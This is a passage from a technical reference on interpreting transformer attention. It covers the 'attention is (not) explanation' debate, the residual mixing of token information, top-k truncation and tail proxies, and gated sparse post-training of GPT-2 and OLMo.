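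Contribution weights also depend on how a token is removed. The start token in the previous section's sink example has a value vector of (0, 0), so its contribution is zero and setting that vector to zero changes nothing. But removing the token from the softmax would make the output almost eight times as long, because the other tokens' weights would increase to sum to 1.

Contributions also depend on where zero lies. Adding the same vector to every value vector adds that vector to every output, since the weights sum to 1. A later layer could subtract it, so the model would lose no information. In the opening example, weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) on values of 0, 1 and 2 give contributions of (0, 0, 1). If the values are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the contributions are (0.25, 0, 0.75). Contribution weights are therefore safer for comparing tokens within one model than as exact shares of responsibility.

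### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights explain before most of this work on transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that process a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that passes information along the text in both directions. A single attention step then averages the resulting vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and medical records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

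"Attention is not Explanation" first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1.

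Then they kept the rest of the model fixed and replaced the weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model's weights highlighted the word "waste". Very different weights, which highlighted "was", gave the same prediction, and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights that had almost no overlap with the originals. Detecting diabetes in medical records was an exception. There, changing the weights changed positive predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

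Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map can't show why a model made its prediction if a very different heat map would have led to the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search for alternative weights had set them freely for each text, whereas in a working model the same trained component computes the weights for every text. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. A film review in the dataset has 179 tokens on average, and the model reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many different weighted averages of the tokens give the same answer.

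"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the model with equal attention weights. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so those datasets can't show whether learned weights explain anything. On one of them, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Another test compared models trained from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between training runs. They varied a great deal for negative diabetes cases, so it is less surprising that a search can also find different weights.

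For the third test, they gave the weights to a simple model that looks at each word separately. In the fourth, they trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while using weights as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores, with the adversarial model's weights in the last row:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
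|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, the adversarial model's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

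The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned on its own, so they must have been higher on informative words. The adversarial weights helped much less on three of the four datasets. But the adversarial models could still match the original F1 scores with weights that clearly differed from the original ones, although by less than in Jain and Wallace's search. A BiLSTM can move information from an informative word to its neighbors, which probably explains how a model can predict well while giving high weights to the wrong words.

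The two papers disagree more about what an explanation is than about the results. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. They accept that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from the weights. A claim about selection, as this reference defines it, is meant as a faithful explanation.

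Later work found limits to this result. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), adversarial training didn't produce different weights for question answering and sentence inference. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), moving the weights away from their original values greatly reduced accuracy when the model kept its trained parameters, but not when a new model learned to use different weights. Both findings support Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a model's attention weights and its parameters fit together.

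### What carries over to transformers

The correlations and F1 scores come from models with one attention step just before the prediction, so they don't transfer to a language model with hundreds of heads. The argument about alternative weights still applies there, because Brunner and colleagues proved that when the input is long, other attention weights would give a transformer head exactly the same output, not just the same final prediction. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained self-attention models to display misleading weights with very little loss of accuracy.

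Replacing the weights is harder to interpret in a transformer. If a prediction stays the same after one head's weights are replaced, those weights may not matter, or other heads may have supplied the same information. A model that does well with equal weights in one head may still need selective weights in another. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the dispute as one reason researchers moved from looking at attention maps to changing heads and measuring the effect.

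Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added up to 2 points to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models. At the highest setting, these tokens received 16 to 24 percent more weight at a distance of five tokens. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model and seemed to get worse in the larger one, while gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT. Yet the words themselves can matter, since replacing nearby prepositions in OPT usually did more harm than replacing the same number of content words.

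Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through the content of their vectors rather than the amount of weight they receive. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that adding weight to a whole class of words doesn't help. Applying the same boost to every head could help some and disturb others, and the original weights may already have been close to optimal. The researchers also didn't confirm that the boost shifted weight at the longer distances where they looked for an effect, and they ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds.

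### A position is not a word

From the second layer on, the vector for "dog" also contains information from other words, so a weight on "dog" applies to that information too. To estimate how much of a vector comes from each input token, Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each vector inside BERT responds to small changes in each token. They divided each token's effect by the total for all tokens to get its share.

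| Point in BERT | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| After layer 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| After layer 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Even after one layer, the word labeling a column of the heat map typically accounts for less than a third of the influence on its vector. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, though distant words gain influence in later layers. These shares are approximate because they describe the vector's response to very small changes and ignore effects that cancel out.

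The original word is still easy to recover. Applying a linear transformation to the last layer's vectors and then finding the closest input token identified 93 percent of the words. The labels on a heat map are therefore correct but incomplete, because a vector can preserve the identity of "dog" while most of its content concerns the rest of the sentence.

The same effect appears in Jain and Wallace's models. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on long film reviews. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* found that weights agree better with the importance of the vectors they multiply than with the importance of the input words. Much of the mismatch between weights and the importance of words therefore arises before the attention step.

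Some heads depend on this mixing. When the copying heads described in the previous section attend to "dog" after reading "old", a heat map shows a bright cell on "dog", but the heads are matching the trace of the earlier "old" in that vector. If a different word were in that position, the heads could give it the same weight and copy it instead.

In a model with a causal mask, the first token is the only one whose vector can't contain information from other tokens. At any layer, a large weight on that position is therefore a weight on that token alone, but in most language models that token is the attention sink.

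## Testing selection by removing small weights

Removing a head's small weights directly tests functional sparsity. The usual method, top-$k$ truncation, keeps the $k$ highest weights for each query, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the kept weights to sum to 1.

### What truncation does to one output

Let $\tau$ be the total weight of the dropped tokens. Let $m_{\text{kept}}$ be the average value vector of the kept tokens, weighted by their attention weights, and let $m_{\text{dropped}}$ be the same average for the dropped ones. The full output is a mixture of the two:

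$$o = (1-\tau)\,m_{\text{kept}} + \tau\,m_{\text{dropped}} .$$

After truncation only $m_{\text{kept}}$ is left, so the change is

$$o - m_{\text{kept}} = \tau\,(m_{\text{dropped}} - m_{\text{kept}}) .$$

The size of the error is therefore the discarded weight times the distance between the two averages. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity, which the first section took from Yang and Li.

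Consider two heads that each lose 10 percent of their weight:

| Head | Average of kept tokens | Average of dropped tokens | Full output | Error | Error as a share of the full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped tokens resemble the kept ones | (4, 3) | (3.6, 3.3) | (3.96, 3.03) | 0.05 | 1% |
| Kept token is an attention sink | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 100% |

When the kept token is a sink, truncation removes everything the head contributes. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B found many heads in which the kept token would be a sink for a sizeable share of queries. The lost output is small in absolute terms, though, and the layer would have added it to a vector that may be much larger, so losing it may or may not affect the model's predictions.

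Measures that compare only the weights can't tell these two heads apart. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, measure the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two lists of probabilities. They prove that it depends only on the discarded weight:

$$D = \ln 2 + \frac{1-\tau}{2}\ln(1-\tau) - \frac{2-\tau}{2}\ln(2-\tau) .$$

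$D$ is 0.036 for both heads in the table, out of a maximum of 0.69. So "information loss" in this sense describes the weights, not the head's output.

The amount of weight discarded depends strongly on which tokens are kept. Fan and Tan tested GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, keeping 32 per query. They found that keeping the 32 tokens with the largest weights discarded 20 percent of the total weight, keeping a window of 32 tokens discarded 63 percent, and keeping 32 random tokens discarded 97 percent. Random selection discards 97 percent on average however the weights are distributed, because 32 is about 3 percent of 1,024. The window probably discards so much partly because GPT-2's first token, which acts as an attention sink, lies outside it for most queries.

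A fixed $k$ also discards more as the text grows. In BERT, Tzachristas and colleagues measured the weight outside the top 16 tokens and the number of tokens needed to keep 99 percent:

| Text length | Weight outside the top 16 | Tokens needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16% | 60 |
| 256 | 21% | 108 |
| 512 | 26% | 206 |

At all three lengths, the 16th and 17th highest scores differed by less than 0.1 on average. The first dropped token therefore typically had more than 90 percent of the weight of the last kept token, so a cut at 16 doesn't separate chosen tokens from rejected ones. Some heads do have a clear boundary. In paragraphs of about 15 tokens, keeping 99 percent of the weight took an average of 1.1 tokens in one head and all of the tokens in another.

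### How few tokens a pretrained model needs

The error in a head's output matters only if it changes what the model does. Synk, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, applied top-$k$ truncation to Llama models without retraining them. On common benchmarks with questions of about 1,000 tokens, the newer models matched their full-attention performance when each query attended to only 10 tokens.

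On RULER's long-context tasks, the number of tokens needed varied greatly. The table gives the share of the context needed to reach 95 percent of the full-attention score, and the last column converts that share into tokens for a 128,000-token context.

| Task | Share needed | Tokens out of 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Find one planted fact | 0.001% | 1 |
| Track variables | 0.11% | 140 |
| Answer questions about documents | 0.23% | 290 |
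| Harder versions of the planted-fact task | 0.27% | 350 |
| Count words | 8.87% | 11,400 |

The order makes sense because a planted fact is in one place, while a word count depends on occurrences throughout the text. Across task types, the share needed correlated at 0.85 with the entropy of the attention weights. Word counting probably accounts for much of that correlation, since it needs more than 30 times as much as any other task in the table.

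The thresholds are approximate for the longest texts. At 131,072 tokens, the average RULER score was 73.6 with 128 tokens kept, 58.5 with 8,192 kept, and 75.2 with full attention. Keeping more tokens can only reduce the discarded weight, so something other than the discarded weight must have affected these scores.

Other experiments also find that models tolerate heavy truncation. *Kascade* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B answered questions that require combining several documents as accurately with the top 2.5 percent of tokens as with all of them. This test used the true weights to choose the tokens, but practical methods have to predict which weights will be large. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, 2025) compared six methods on nine tasks and found that the best way to do this depends on the task.

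Synk and colleagues truncated attention only while the model generated its answer, and the answer's own tokens remained fully visible. In their largest experiments, the model first processed the whole context with full attention, so the vector stored at one position could already contain information from many others. The figure of one token in 128,000 therefore refers to stored vectors rather than words, and it doesn't mean that a model could process a long document by attending to one token at a time.

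### Replacing the tail with an average

Dropping the tail (the tokens outside the top $k$) removes both its weight and its content. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAttention*, replace the tail with a proxy. In the simplest version, a single token represents all $N$ dropped tokens. Its value vector is the unweighted average of theirs, and its score is their average score $\bar s$ plus $\ln N$. The added term makes the proxy count as $N$ tokens, since $e^{\bar s + \ln N} = N e^{\bar s}$.

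The proxy would be exact if all the dropped tokens had the same score. Otherwise it gets too little weight, because the exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials. It also doesn't account for any differences between the value vectors of higher-scoring and lower-scoring tokens. The full method reduces both errors by sorting tokens into clusters with similar scores, giving each cluster its own proxy, and computing exact attention for more tokens in the clusters where a proxy would be least accurate.

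Yu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on seven difficult RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens. The model scored 87.0 with full attention and 86.3 when it read the equivalent of 1 percent of the context, including the proxies. The best competing method scored 48.2 at the same budget.

Only part of this advantage comes from the proxies. At a budget of 5 percent, a method that represented the tail by a random sample scored 67.4. Replacing the sample with proxies raised the score to 77.9, and also choosing better tokens to read exactly raised it to 86.7. The choice matters so much because a practical selection method can leave heavily weighted tokens in the tail. At a 1 percent budget, selecting the true top tokens leaves 9 percent of the weight in the tail, but HashAttention, a practical selection method, leaves 29 percent. Most of the weight it discards is therefore on tokens that belonged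 in the top group.

Random sampling did worse than dropping the tail at small budgets, because a small sample usually misses the few heavy tokens in the tail and gives too much weight to the light ones it includes. A proxy avoids this problem because it uses every dropped token.

Tasks that combine information from the whole text, such as finding the most frequent words, depend most on the tail of small weights, which can matter together even though no single one does. If a few averages can replace thousands of tokens without lowering the score, the model needs roughly what those tokens have in common, not their differences. This is a weaker kind of functional sparsity than being able to drop the tokens.

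### Why a harmless removal is not yet selection

If a model does equally well without a group of tokens, their contribution at that step was redundant. Other tokens or another head may have supplied the same information, or the task may not have needed it. The result doesn't show that the kept tokens were special. In the first section's example of four tokens with identical value vectors, it makes no difference which of them a head keeps.

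A simple control would be to keep a different group of $k$ tokens, such as those ranked $k+1$ to $2k$. If the model does just as well, the top $k$ were not essential either. If it fails, the head depends on what the top tokens contribute, which is one of the two conditions for selection. Cunningham and Cirone's experiments, which removed high-ranked as well as low-ranked tokens, come closer to this control than truncation alone does. Testing the other condition, that a token gets its weight because of its content or position, requires changing the input.

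Attention sinks make results at small values of $k$ especially hard to interpret. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Synk and colleagues tested, the first token gets most of the weight on average. With $k = 1$, most heads would probably keep only that token. The model would still succeed at the planted-fact task if a few heads gave their largest weight to the fact. Success at $k = 1$ is therefore evidence that a few heads are enough for this task, but it doesn't show that every head selects an important token.

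Truncation can improve a result, so a large change in a head's output isn't always harmful. Yang and Li analyse a head that must recover one relevant token among many irrelevant ones. Suppose the relevant token gets 0.3 of the weight under softmax and 0.95 after truncation, and the kept and dropped background tokens have the same average value vector. If the task needs only the relevant token's value vector, truncation cuts the error from 0.7 to 0.05 times the distance between that vector and the background average. If the ideal output is 20 percent relevant token and 80 percent background, truncation raises the error from 0.1 to 0.75 times that distance. With these numbers, truncation helps whenever the relevant token should make up more than 62.5 percent of the output.

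Mohsenvand obtained the same benefit by lowering the temperature in the SET experiment. Yang and Li prove that such a threshold exists in their simplified model. But in real retrieval and aggregation tasks, their estimate of the relevant token's share did not by itself adequately predict whether truncation would help.

### Why a penalty on softmax weights leaves leaks

Researchers can also train a model to use fewer connections instead of removing them after training. The most common penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the L1 norm), has no effect when applied to softmax attention weights. These weights are positive and sum to 1 for every query, so the penalty is always 1.

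Penalizing entropy pushes the weights towards a single token, but it never makes the others exactly zero. These small weights can add up, since 10,000 tokens with weights of 0.00001 together hold 10 percent of the total. Training can also offset a penalty on weights by making value vectors longer. If a token's weight halves and its value vector doubles in length, the head passes on as much from that token as before.

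What researchers want to penalize is the number of open connections, known as the L0 norm. For softmax this number is always the number of visible tokens, so it gives training nothing to reduce. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues solve this by adding a gate to each connection. The gate $A_{ij}$ between query $i$ and key $j$ is a random number that is either 0 or 1:

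$$P(A_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

A closed gate multiplies the softmax weight by 0, so the value vector contributes nothing, however long it is. The expected number of open gates is the sum of each gate's probability of being open. Unlike the count itself, this sum changes smoothly with the queries and keys, so gradient descent can reduce it. A standard approximation lets the training signal pass through the random choice of 0 or 1.

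Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at or below a target. It puts more emphasis on prediction when the loss is above the target, and more on closing gates when the loss is below it. The model therefore becomes sparser until closing more gates would push the loss above the target.

The method doesn't rescale the gated weights, so they don't have to sum to 1, and a query can close all its gates and receive nothing. Sparsemax and entmax also give exact zeros, but they always leave at least one token with positive weight. With gates, a head can switch off without a sink. In a version of GPT-2 trained this way, weight on the first token almost disappeared from layer 5 onward, while in the original it stayed high through the later layers. This is consistent with the explanation that heads use sinks to switch off.

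### Sparse versions of two language models

Draye and colleagues started from trained models and continued training them with gates, which they call sparse post-training:

| Model | Text length in tokens | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B, 7 billion parameters | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

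Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. Those targets correspond to a perplexity about 2 percent higher than before for GPT-2 and 4 percent higher for OLMo. OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks.

A causal mask allows 2,080 connections per head in a text of 64 tokens. If the 0.22 percent refers to these, the average head in GPT-2 has fewer than five open connections for the whole text, but the model's 144 heads together have about ten per token. In OLMo, the same calculation gives about one connection per query in each head.

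The method also worked with a longer context in a preliminary test. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens kept about 0.4 percent of its connections. It found a planted fact 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for a version that received the same extra training without gates.

Draye and colleagues then measured the size of each model's circuit for a particular behavior, meaning the set of components responsible for it. They gave the model a prompt and a slightly altered version that leads to a different answer, and ranked each component by how much the answer changed when they replaced its activity with that from the altered prompt. Then they kept only the top-ranked components working normally and counted how many it took to recover 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

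For a task that required copying a letter sequence, the circuit had 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one. The 9 heads showed the regular pattern of induction heads. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in connections, because the penalty does not directly require a behavior to depend on fewer heads. The sparse GPT-2 had about 450 times fewer connections to begin with, so its circuits have fewer connections partly because of the method. A smaller circuit is easier to study, but it describes the sparse model and not necessarily the original.

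Draye and colleagues report that imposing a strict top-$k$ limit on a trained model breaks its performance. This seems to conflict with the results of Synk and colleagues, but the two settings are very different. Synk and colleagues truncated attention only during generation and kept at least one context token, usually many more, for every query in every head. In the sparse GPT-2, most queries in a typical head have no open connection. Models tolerate moderate truncation without further training, but this degree of sparsity took a lot of training, roughly 20 billion tokens for GPT-2 if each step used one batch.

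### Was the sparse pattern already there?

These results could mean that the original model already relied on a few important connections and training only removed the rest. They could also mean that training built a new way of doing the same job. The original heat maps would contain a hidden selection only in the first case.

The nearly unchanged loss doesn't show that the sparse models work the same way as the original, because the training procedure keeps the loss close to the original's. The researchers also trained the sparse models to imitate the original's predictions, which keeps the outputs similar but allows the models to produce them differently. In a small experiment, two transformers learned to add two-digit numbers correctly in different ways. The standard one spread information over many positions. The other, trained with a penalty on connections from the start, first attended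 to the digits it had to add and then to the carry when there was one.

Draye and colleagues compared the original GPT-2 with the sparse one. On two tasks, the models shared 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads. To compare individual connections, they matched the open gates in each sparse head against the same number of top weights in the corresponding original head. The overlap was 5 to 10 percent, versus 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. They conclude that training reorganized the computation rather than only pruning it.

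That is probably right, but both figures are hard to interpret. The overlap expected by chance depends on how long the lists of heads are. Two random lists of 10 of GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 7 percent of their entries, while two random lists of 60 would share 42 percent. An overlap of 40 to 50 percent is therefore strong evidence of continuity if the lists are short, but almost no evidence if they are long.

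Attention sinks may make the measured overlap between the two models' connections too low. Many of the largest weights in the original GPT-2 are on the first token, which the later layers of the sparse model hardly use. Unless the comparison left out the first token, the two sets of connections would differ even if all the connections that carry content were the same. The comparison would be fairer if it ranked the original's connections by their contribution to the output instead of by weight.

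A better comparison would test the sparse pattern in the original model. For each text, researchers could record which connections the sparse model leaves open, close all the others in the original without retraining it, and measure the loss. They shouldn't rescale the remaining weights, because that would amplify heads that had produced almost no output. They should also run the test with the first token's connections left open, since pretrained models depend on that token.

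If the original model still predicts well with the sparse pattern, that pattern was already sufficient before training. If it fails about as badly as with the same number of random connections, training must have built the pattern or changed the information those connections carry. If the result is in between, a follow-up experiment could freeze the original parameters and train only separate gates. If training the gates alone reaches a similar sparsity at the same loss, the original model contained a sparse solution, though perhaps not the one post-training found.

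A sparse pattern that was already sufficient in the original model might not be the one the model relied on, because a redundant model can contain several sufficient patterns. Researchers therefore also need to run the opposite test, removing only the connections in the sparse pattern and keeping the rest. If the loss rises sharply, and by more than when they remove other connections with similar weights, the original model depended on the pattern. If the loss barely changes, the same information was also available through other connections.

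Whichever reading is right, sparse post-training shows that a model can reach nearly the same loss with very few connections between tokens, so dense attention wasn't necessary for that level of performance at the text lengths tested. Like the comparison between softmax and sigmoid models, this is a finding about the task, and it doesn't show how the original model solved it.
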